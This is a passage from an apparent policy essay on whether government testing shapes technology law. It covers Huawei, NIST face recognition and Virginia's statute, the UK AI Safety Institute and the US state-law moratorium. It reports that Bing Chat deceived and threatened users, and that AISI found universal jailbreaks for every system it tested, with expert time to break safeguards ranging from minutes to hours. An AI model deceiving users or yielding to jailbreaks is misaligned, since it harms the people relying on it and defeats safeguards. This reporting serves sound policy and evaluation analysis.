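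The centre's staff had British security clearance and access to Huawei's source code, the human-readable text of its programs. They searched the code for weaknesses and attacked the equipment as a hacker would. To check that British networks were running the code they had inspected, they also tried to build the finished software from it and compare the result with what operators had installed. Huawei built its software so irregularly that the centre could not make this comparison reliably.

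In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether a centre staffed by Huawei employees could be independent. The government responded in 2014 by setting up an oversight board with members from government, the operators and Huawei. The head of the NCSC later chaired it. Each year the board told the prime minister's National Security Adviser how much confidence the centre's work justified. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated", and the 2017 report agreed.

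In July 2018, however, the HCSEC Oversight Board offered "only limited assurance" in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, because the centre had found problems in Huawei's engineering. In March 2019 the board described "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering and security competence, according to *UK Officials Find Serious Security Flaws in Huawei Equipment* (Corbett, 2019). Computer Weekly's *Huawei making no progress on addressing security concerns* quotes the board as finding "no material progress" since the previous year. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, some old enough to have publicly known flaws. Anyone fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find and replace every affected copy.

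These findings did not settle the question of Beijing's intentions, which had led to the tests. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the law firm Skadden, pointed out that the board did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. Huawei's bad software was a reason for caution but not evidence of a plot, since careless programming leaves openings for any capable attacker, whether Chinese, Russian or criminal. The centre did not examine Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's main competitors, in the same depth, so nobody could say how much worse Huawei's software was.

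The government did not ban Huawei in 2018 or 2019, but in January 2020 it decided to keep the company out of the most sensitive parts of the new 5G mobile networks and limit it to 35 per cent of the rest. The NCSC's published reasons included the board's findings, a Chinese law that can oblige companies to help the intelligence services, and China's record of cyberattacks. The inclusion of the board's findings is the clearest sign of the centre's influence. The centre also gave officials an argument for letting Huawei stay, since they could say they knew its equipment well enough to manage the risk.

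In May 2020 the US Commerce Department barred chipmakers anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips designed by Huawei, unless they had a licence. On 14 July the British government announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It explained that Huawei would have to replace its usual chips with unfamiliar ones, and that the NCSC could no longer be confident of managing the risks.

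The order of events is strong evidence that the oversight board did not cause the ban. The board's 2018 and 2019 reports were available for both decisions, and its next report did not come out until October 2020. In that report, which Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* summarises, the board again offered limited assurance and even noted that the centre's own capability had improved. The sanctions can explain why the government changed its mind between January and July, but the published findings cannot, because they were the same in both months.

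Other things had changed besides the sanctions. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei and cut the government's majority to 24, and relations with China had deteriorated over Covid-19 and Hong Kong. Some ministers may have welcomed the sanctions as a technical reason for a decision they already wanted to make. Huawei blamed American trade policy. Yet the official explanation gives the centre an indirect role, because Britain had tolerated Huawei's equipment on the condition that it could be tested, and the sanctions threatened to make years of knowledge about the equipment obsolete.

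The July announcement did not legally bind the operators. The Telecommunications (Security) Act, which became law in November 2021, gave ministers the power to restrict the use of a supplier's equipment on national security grounds. In October 2022 the government used that power to issue a binding direction to 35 operators. The act also imposed general security duties on all operators, with fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover.

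The general duties came out of a government review of the telecoms supply chain. It began in late 2018, a few months after the first "limited assurance" report, and concluded in July 2019 that operators had too little commercial reason to invest in security. The review concerned the whole industry, and the duties would make sense even if Huawei had never existed. The act lists matters for ministers to consider before restricting a supplier, including the quality and security of its products, how it develops them, and who owns or controls it. The criteria about products fit the evaluation centre's work, and the fear of China would explain the one about ownership. The centre may have taught British officials to treat bad engineering as a security problem in itself. This would be a plausible case of conceptual use, though officials could have learned it from other sources. The centre's findings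 helped weaken Huawei's position before the 2020 ban, but without the sanctions the January limit would probably have stood for longer.

### Face recognition

NIST has compared face recognition programs for more than two decades. Companies and universities submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them on photographs from government files. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, examined whether the algorithms made more mistakes with some groups than others. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American police mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration applications, and pictures of travellers at the border.

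A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the system reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but produces more false positives. Most operators use a single threshold for everyone, so a group whose faces tend to get higher similarity scores will have more false positives.

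Grother and colleagues found the largest differences in false positives. Rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. If a system wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 among people from one country, a hundredfold difference would mean one pair in 1,000 among people from another. With the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces. With the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

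False negatives usually varied by less than a factor of three. In the mugshots, white and African American people had the lowest rates. Some very accurate algorithms for searching databases showed no detectable differences in false positives.

Critics and defenders of the technology both found support in these results. Critics emphasised the factor of 100. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents manufacturers of security equipment, argued that the best systems performed far more evenly across racial groups than the public had heard. They disagreed partly about which algorithms to look at, since buyers can choose the best one but the average citizen has no say in what the local police buy.

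NIST officials presented the results to congressional committees in January and February 2020. That June, Senator Edward Markey and others introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and penalised states that allowed their police to use it. Supporters cited NIST's figures, but the timing is better explained by the murder of George Floyd in May and news of the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom software had misidentified. Other bills, including the Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act of 2020 and the Facial Recognition Act of 2022, would have required warrants or regular testing. None of these bills became law.

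In 2021 Virginia banned local and campus police from using face recognition unless a statute specifically authorised it. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) reports that recent murders in Northern Virginia, including those by a serial killer, "loomed large" in the debate over relaxing the ban, because supporters thought the software could have helped the police. In April 2022 the state replaced the ban with a list of 14 permitted uses, such as identifying suspects, victims and missing people. The police could not cite a match in a warrant application.

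The Code of Virginia's *§ 52-4.5. Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* limited the state's purchasing office to algorithms that NIST had evaluated. An algorithm had to have "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant set of photographs in a NIST report, and it had to show "minimal performance variations across demographics". This is an evaluation-based trigger. NIST had no authority over the Virginia police, but its evaluations determined which products they could lawfully use.

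The 98 per cent figure has little to do with NIST's main finding about race. A true positive rate of 98 per cent is the same as a false negative rate of 2 per cent, and the largest differences between groups were in false positives. The law set no numerical limit for false positives and did not define "minimal". The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) tells police that the law requires 98 per cent "across all demographic groups", which is stricter than what the code required. The purchasing office applied the law through the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which required 98 per cent on five sets of photographs for algorithms that compare two pictures, or on three sets for algorithms that search a database. The directive repeated the condition about demographics without adding a number.

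This approach has a reasonable defence. Grother and colleagues explain that police investigators often set the threshold to zero and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50. Every search then returns innocent people, whatever their race, and the main risk is that a human examiner picks the wrong one. Virginia dealt with that risk by requiring a second examiner to confirm initial findings and by keeping matches out of warrant applications. For this kind of search, the true positive rate is a sensible measure of the software's usefulness. But it does not measure whether examiners make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and NIST had not tested the examiners.

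Tying a law to NIST's test also caused practical difficulties. NIST's programme did not certify products or set a pass mark, as the Security Industry Association acknowledged. In 2023 NIST dropped the name "Face Recognition Vendor Test", which appears in the statute. Software also changes after a test. The purchasing office approved numbered versions of algorithms and told the police to check with the supplier that they had the right one. Yet the state police's system at first received new versions automatically during routine maintenance, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025).

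Hardly any police forces used the software. The department found that none had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. It then surveyed 199 local and campus forces, and 151 of the 154 that gave usable replies said they had not used it. Most of the forces that had never considered it said they lacked the money or had not thought about it, and only a few cited the rules. Three forces had used it without reporting it, two because of continuing investigations and one because it did not know it had to. The state police stopped using their system in March 2024, having reported no searches in the previous two years. The Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) again recorded none. Police in the city of Bristol started a programme in June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*.

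The 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *§ 23.1-815.1. Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the wording of the 2021 ban, which does not mention NIST, then came back into force for campus police.

NIST's testing programme easily passes three of the four checks in Virginia. It existed long before the law, the statute names it, and the main technical condition could not work without it. The rival causes explain why the legislature lifted the ban, rather than why the law relied on NIST's tests. Lawmakers wanted the police to have the technology back, and a federal test made it easier to promise that the technology would be accurate. The law therefore used NIST's scores directly, while making the rules for local police more permissive. The 2019 report on demographic differences had a weaker effect. It may have encouraged the clause about "minimal" variations,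 but concern about racial bias was widespread by then, and the clause contains none of the report's figures.

### What helped findings reach the law

The three cases differ in several features that might make a finding easier to turn into a rule.

| Feature | Train control | Huawei | Face recognition in Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or crime | Chatsworth collision hastened the law | None | Murders built support for lifting a ban |
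| Named product | No, any system with the right functions | One company's equipment | Numbered versions of algorithms |
| Measurable score | Estimates of costs and benefits | No, a judgement of "limited assurance" | True positive rate of 98 per cent |
| Purchaser with leverage | None | Operators, under government pressure | State purchasing office |

Accidents mattered most when Congress already had a bill ready. The Chatsworth train collision could speed up the rail act because Congress had spent a year writing it. Congress had no agreed bill on face recognition when Robert Williams was arrested, and six years later there is still no federal law. Accidents affect when a law passes more than what it contains, as the coal mine disasters had also shown.

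When a finding names a product, the government can make a narrow rule. The British government could exclude Huawei without setting out what makes telecoms equipment secure in general. But people's other opinions of the company also affect how they see the finding, and in Huawei's case it was soon impossible to separate concern about bad software from fear of China.

A score is easy to copy into a statute, and officials with no technical training can apply it. A finding of "limited assurance" had no fixed consequence, so the government could respond with a ban, a 35 per cent limit or nothing, and at different times it did all three. But legislators who adopt a score also adopt whatever the test measures, as Virginia did with true positives. Regulators can also use numbers to argue against a rule. For years, the FRA used precise estimates for train control to justify not requiring it.

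A government can act on a finding through its own purchases, without regulating an industry. Virginia only had to tell its police what software they could use, not tell companies how to build it. The federal government has the same power over its agencies and had the same NIST results, so that power was clearly not enough by itself to produce a similar rule.

The cost of compliance probably matters as much as any of these features. Positive train control cost the railways billions of dollars, and they resisted it for decades. The companies on Virginia's list had already submitted their algorithms to NIST, so the new rule cost them almost nothing. Removing Huawei equipment was expensive for British operators, and they got seven years to do it.

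Three cases cannot show how much each feature contributed, particularly when some kind of law followed in all three. The 76 recommendations on which the FRA had not acted would make a useful comparison, since some of them must also have followed a fatal accident or concerned a specific piece of equipment.

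## 2023: The promise to study AI before regulating it

On 26 October 2023 the British government chose to investigate AI before legislating, roughly the order the Franklin Institute had proposed for boilers. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) told an audience at the Royal Society in London that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help criminals with fraud and cyberattacks. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely case, humanity might lose control of AI completely. He nevertheless said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

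Sunak, then prime minister, gave two reasons for studying AI before regulating it. He said that his government would always presume in favour of innovation, as "a point of principle", and he asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don’t yet fully understand". Test results could provide the missing understanding, but they would not remove the presumption. A minister who held both views could therefore receive an alarming result and still decline to legislate.

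He was less patient with companies testing their own models, which he called "marking their own homework", and argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He announced that Britain would set up AISI to examine new models for dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), ministers published their first paper on what frontier models could do on the same day, drawing partly on intelligence assessments.

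### The Bletchley summit

A week later Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration attributed the risks of frontier models partly to abilities that "are not fully understood". Its agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on those risks. It did not require countries to wait for that understanding before passing AI laws.

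A smaller group, made up of ten countries without China, the EU and the main Western AI companies, endorsed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested frontier models before and after release, and planned to share results with countries where the models would be available. The companies took on no legal duty. AISI's first task was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that until then only the developers had tested new models, and that this had to change.

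AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that Sunak had announced in April with £100 million in funding. The UK government gave AISI the mission, in its founding paper, of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI was to pass its findings to policymakers and regulators and serve as an early warning system. The paper did not name any finding that would lead to a law. The summit's other product, a report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the state of AI science, was to contain no recommendations on regulation.

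### The argument in five premises

Neither Sunak nor his officials set out the learn-then-regulate argument formally. To justify putting off a law, it needs at least these premises:

1. Governments know too little about AI to write good laws now.
2. State testing will supply the missing knowledge.
3. That knowledge will reach lawmakers.
4. Lawmakers will act on it.
5. Waiting costs less than passing a bad law.

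If any of them is false, testing may still be worthwhile, for example because developers fix the flaws that testers find. But testing is no longer a good reason to postpone legislation.

### How much governments knew

Sunak could point out that even developers do not always know what their models might become capable of. The vagueness of the term "AI" also makes it hard to regulate. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of experience with dangerous technologies, lists AI among the "weakly defined" ones because the name covers many different activities. Laws for such a category tend to cover too much or too little, and researchers can get round them with small changes, as they did with clumsy bans on cloning.

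Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied to Sunak on the day of the speech, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He called the claim of ignorance "overly bleak", since researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. He also denied that a legislature has to understand a technology before setting limits on it. The EU's Data Protection Directive already contained rules on automated processing in 1995, and laws against discrimination apply whatever software an employer uses. Mittelstadt argued that if governments wait until the effects are clear, companies decide what is feasible to regulate.

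His examples are convincing for harms that the law already recognises. A court can decide whether an employer discriminated without knowing how the software ranked the applicants. The examples are less convincing for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. A regulator then needs to know whether the model gives useful help and whether its safeguards hold, and in 2023 few people outside the companies could find out. The premise is therefore much stronger for weapons and loss of control than for privacy or bias, yet Sunak used it to put off legislation on AI in general.

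### What testing can supply

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can easily change how it develops but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Companies have invested in the technology and customers have come to depend on it, so both will resist change. Collingridge had in mind technologies such as nuclear power and the car.

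Government testing looks like a way out of this dilemma. If officials can examine a model before its release, they may learn about a danger while few people depend on the model and a rule would cause little disruption. Governments also have secret knowledge about weapons that no university team could use in a test.

But a laboratory test mainly shows what a model can do, and many harms depend on what people do with it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that the available evidence is skewed towards what is easy to measure. For instance, developers can readily train a language model to stop insulting a group of people, while subtler prejudices remain in its choice of words. A lack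 of accidents can also mislead. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth.

Companies also choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. AISI can reduce this dependence on companies by producing its own evidence, but can't eliminate it as long as companies decide whether to give it access.

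Defenders of testing can accept all this and rightly say that an incomplete picture is better than none, but that doesn't justify delaying regulation. Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and continuing to look for mistakes after a decision. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars who cite the dilemma rarely engage with this part of his work. Applied to legislation, his remedy would favour a modest law that parliament can easily amend over both a sweeping law and no law.

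The dilemma has also proved less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road but eventually made manufacturers clean them up. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers added several layers of protection against failures they could not fully predict. When biologists began to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, a moratorium halted the work while experts assessed the danger. Sunak's plan, by contrast, delayed legislation without pausing AI development.

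### From a test result to a law

AISI is better placed than the Franklin Institute was, since its officials can brief ministers directly rather than depending on a printed report that few people see. In Britain, where ministers control most of the legislative timetable, informing a few people may be enough. But ordinary members of parliament see only what the government decides to publish. If ministers receive a worrying result and choose to do nothing, their critics may not know to ask about it. Confidential briefings for parliamentary committees could reduce this problem, though committee members could not use the details in public debate.

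Getting lawmakers to act is harder. Sunak had told the country that AI might help people build biological weapons, so he could hardly have ignored his own institute if it had confirmed this. But nothing obliged him or his successors to legislate, and there is always more to learn. Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often exploited this by calling for more research to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also quote three calls for better evidence without attribution and invite readers to guess the subject of each. They come from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of climate policy in 1990, and members of Congress objecting to a Californian AI bill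 in 2024.

The comparison with tobacco companies is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove Sunak wrong. The companies were wrong to ask for more evidence because good evidence against smoking already existed, and the same request can be reasonable when such evidence doesn't exist. A better way to tell an honest request for evidence from a stalling tactic is to ask what result would be enough to justify regulation, which Sunak did not specify.

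In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and his co-authors recommended "if-then" protocols in *Science* as a remedy. These protocols specify in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. Governments already use them in fiscal and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help a novice make a weapon can still agree on what should happen if one does. In a statute, such a protocol would be an evaluation-based trigger. It would make action more likely, but legislators could repeal it and officials could dispute whether a result had set it off.

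### What waiting costs

Part of the case for patience is that one country can achieve little alone. In *Government*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill and Shepley (2023) argued that strict British limits on AI development would do little good if other countries did not impose them. Developers could move abroad, and Britain would at best gain some time before the same technology arrived from elsewhere. They did want Britain to regulate the use of AI. Matthias Holweg, one of the Oxford academics who responded to Sunak, thought most companies would follow EU law whatever Britain decided.

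Against this, the harm may not wait for the research. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, acknowledges that uncertainty makes delay tempting, but warns that serious harm could emerge before any protection is in place. (Britain still had no frontier AI law in late 2026.)

Casper and colleagues think the usual choice between regulating and waiting is badly framed. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt labels at once, because labels produce information.

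They list 15 measures of this kind. Governments could require developers to register frontier models, commission independent risk assessments, report serious incidents and document how to shut a system down. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the measures and partly adopted five more. Britain had adopted one, having an AI institute.

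Casper and colleagues address two obvious objections. The first is that paperwork costs money, but the largest developers had already promised to do much of this work voluntarily. The second is that the information might lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their answer on costs is weaker, because they call the downside of excess paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI without estimating either.

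Casper and colleagues mainly criticized an earlier article by Bommasani and 16 others, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which held that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. They found its proposals vague and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to companies. The *Science* article of 2025 had the same 17 authors and three more, and it listed company ties. It also went much further, arguing that governments "should not remain idle" while evidence is scarce. It called on governments to make large developers publish more about their safety practices, to monitor the effects of AI after release, and to protect outside researchers, whom companies can threaten with bans or lawsuits for attacking a model's safeguards.

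By then the two groups disagreed mostly about how firm to be. Casper and colleagues would require developers to have outsiders assess their models, while the *Science* paper proposed to "incentivize" testing before release. Neither group thought that a government should only test models and wait. If they are right, governments' lack of knowledge is a reason to pass laws that require or encourage testing, and the argument for delay applies only to rules that restrict what companies may build or sell.

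### A worked example

To see how these premises interact, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new type of model will cause serious harm. A rule causes a loss of 20 (in any unit) and prevents the harm entirely. Without a rule, the harm causes a loss of 100, of which 30 occurs while the government waits for the test and 70 occurs later. The test is accurate. If it shows that the model is dangerous, a law follows with probability *u*. If it shows that the model is harmless, the government passes no law and there is no loss.

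Regulating now costs 20 for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the model is harmless. If it is dangerous, people first suffer harm worth 30. After that, either the government passes the law, at a cost of 20, or it does not, and the remaining harm of 70 follows. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.3 × [30 + 20*u* + 70(1 − *u*)] = 30 − 15*u*.

Waiting costs less than 20 only if *u* exceeds two thirds. If the test never leads to a law, waiting costs 30, however accurate the test is. Even if a law always follows, waiting costs 15, a saving of just 5.

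Two thirds is hard to reach, because *u* combines two of the premises. If a bad result has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the right people, and they then have an 80 per cent chance of passing a law, *u* is 64 per cent, which is below two thirds, so the government should have regulated at once. The law also has to come before the later harm, and American coal miners waited decades for a law.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones for AI, and changing them can reverse the answer.

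| Change to the example | Cost of regulating now | Expected cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 − 15*u* | *u* is above 67% |
| The rule costs 25, now or later | 25 | 30 − 13.5*u* | *u* is above 37% |
| The rule prevents only 80% of the harm | 26 | 30 − 10.8*u* | *u* is above 37% |
| Study brings the cost of a later rule down to 10 | 20 | 30 − 18*u* | *u* is above 56% |
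| Delay raises the cost of a later rule to 40 | 20 | 30 − 9*u* | Never |
| Half of the harm falls during the wait | 20 | 30 − 9*u* | Never |

A costlier or less effective rule makes waiting more attractive. If the rule costs more than 30, or prevents less than two thirds of the harm, waiting is cheaper even if no law ever follows. When Gill and Shepley doubt national limits on development, they are in effect claiming that the rule would not be very effective. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to act sooner, because it implies that a later rule will cost more. Sunak was counting on the possibility that study would make the later rule cheaper when he spoke of laws that "make sense".

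The calculation leaves out important factors, including false alarms and the chance to repeal an early law that proves unnecessary. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, but a reporting rule like the one Casper and colleagues propose could operate during the wait. In the original example, every ten percentage points that the rule added to *u* would be worth 1.5.

### The American "learning period"

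In the United States, opponents of state AI laws used a version of the argument that did not depend on testing. In April 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked the House of Representatives to temporarily stop states from regulating AI (Thierer 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). His main concern was the number of different rules. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, he counted more than 1,000 AI measures pending across the country and argued that complying with a patchwork of rules would hurt new companies most. Under the moratorium, states could still have passed laws that did not single out AI.

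The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The text, quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" that restricted AI models or automated decision systems, including laws they had already passed. Senate Republicans led by Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition for states to receive a share of $500 million in federal broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. On 30 June Neil Bradley (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the plan a "national learning period" that would give Congress time to write national rules.

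Sunak had promised to study AI but set no date for finishing. The House's ban would have run for ten years, whatever anyone found out in the meantime. It also covered the states, whose laws are a source of evidence. RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) argued that state laws show Congress what works and what does not. But Thierer's side argued that such experiments are not confined to one state. In testimony to the House, Thierer warned of a "Sacramento Effect", in which California's rules spill over onto companies everywhere.

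Critics also doubted that Congress would use the time. The IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports their objection that Congress had yet to take up a comprehensive AI bill and had so far dealt only with sexually explicit deepfakes. In the worked example's terms, they thought *u* was low. A ten-year wait also makes it much more likely that a large part of any harm occurs before a law can prevent it.

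White House technology advisers, Microsoft and Meta supported the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reported that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about its effect on state laws that protect children and consumers. She negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned it and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the provision entirely. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

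The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell's explanation that Congress "can’t just run over good state consumer protection laws". The senators were choosing between state laws and no laws, so the vote is weak evidence of whether they wanted federal rules on frontier models. The campaign for a moratorium continued after the vote. Thierer repeated his case in later testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*, and cited the support of Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who had come to regret his state's AI law. In December, Sanders and Schneier (2025) were still arguing against a moratorium in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*.

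## 2024 to 2026: What government tests have found

The learn-then-regulate argument depends on state testing giving lawmakers knowledge they lack. The results AISI has published since May 2024 show that its tests are good at measuring what a model can do when skilled people try to get the most from it, and how long its safeguards withstand experts' attempts to break them. The tests provide much less evidence about how often anyone would use the model to do harm.

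If a parliament wanted to require licences for models that can break into company networks, a test could show which models those are. Members would also need an estimate of how many attacks licensing would prevent, which depends on criminals and network defences as well as on the model. Experiments can't determine how many attacks to tolerate in return for the benefits of open access, so members would have to decide that themselves.

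### How an evaluation runs

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, describes the institute's testing procedure in detail. Staff do much of the work before they have a model to test. They map a path from a capability to a harm, such as from programming skill to an attack on a power grid, and write tasks that match the steps on that path. If the concern is misuse by amateurs, the questions have to be worded as an amateur would word them. Staff also try the tasks on people or older models, because a score of 60 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing that biologists with doctorates score about 40 per cent.

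They then preregister the test by writing down the methods and drafting the report of the results, and research directors review both before the model arrives. In most sciences, preregistration stops researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data. AISI's stated reasons have more to do with time, since a company may be about to release the model.

The developer gives AISI access under a voluntary agreement. AISI asks for more than customers get: a "helpful only" version that the company has not trained to refuse requests, a way to switch off other safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). AISI tests the model without safeguards to measure what it can do, and with them to measure how well the company has protected it. AISI gives each company and each test a code name and limits who may see the details.

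Testing has up to three stages. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they show a marked jump in a worrying area, staff spend another week or two looking for better ways to draw out the capability and reading individual successes and failures. If the results still look serious, AISI moves to full expert red-teaming and may run an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only the internet. This stage can take several weeks.

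AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release so that the company can repair weak safeguards. In 2024 it considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluators to certify a system as safe. It hoped to define in advance which results would count as crossing a dangerous threshold, but had not yet done so. A legislature would need those definitions to write requirements triggered by evaluation results.

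### The first results

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. They covered hacking, chemistry, biology, safeguards, and how well the models worked as agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Several models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. They could solve hacking puzzles meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. All of them were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

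That autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American institute gave o1 a set of 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. The institutes published their report on Claude on 19 November, about four weeks after its release, and their report on o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after its release. Legislators, unlike the companies, therefore could not act on the findings before release.

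A rise from 35 to 45 per cent would have shown the legislator that models were improving, which few people doubted, but not what score should trigger a rule. The joint tests were more useful in practice, because anyone who wanted to make pre-deployment testing compulsory could now point out that government staff had done it, at least with companies willing to cooperate.

### Biology, safeguards and loss of control

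By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, and it combined the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of the most useful evidence in the report comes from asking people without specialist training to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. These are odds rather than probabilities, so if 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with the model would have been about 34 per cent.

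This finding is relevant to whether the law should require developers to block such help, or companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. It doesn't show how many people would try to make a weapon, or how many of those who wrote a good plan could carry it out. AISI added that in its internal studies novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gave no success rates. It also reported that the models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but had trouble putting them together in the right order.

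AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours for another system released six months later. More capable models were not generally harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

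Of everything in the report, this may be the most useful result for a legislator. It weakens the hope that protection will improve by itself as the technology does, and so strengthens the case for a legal minimum. It leaves open where to set the minimum. Seven hours of an expert's time might deter an amateur and hardly inconvenience a foreign intelligence service. Nor could a legislator find out which companies had done badly, because AISI left out the names of models and developers. (CAISI did name the developer when it evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.)

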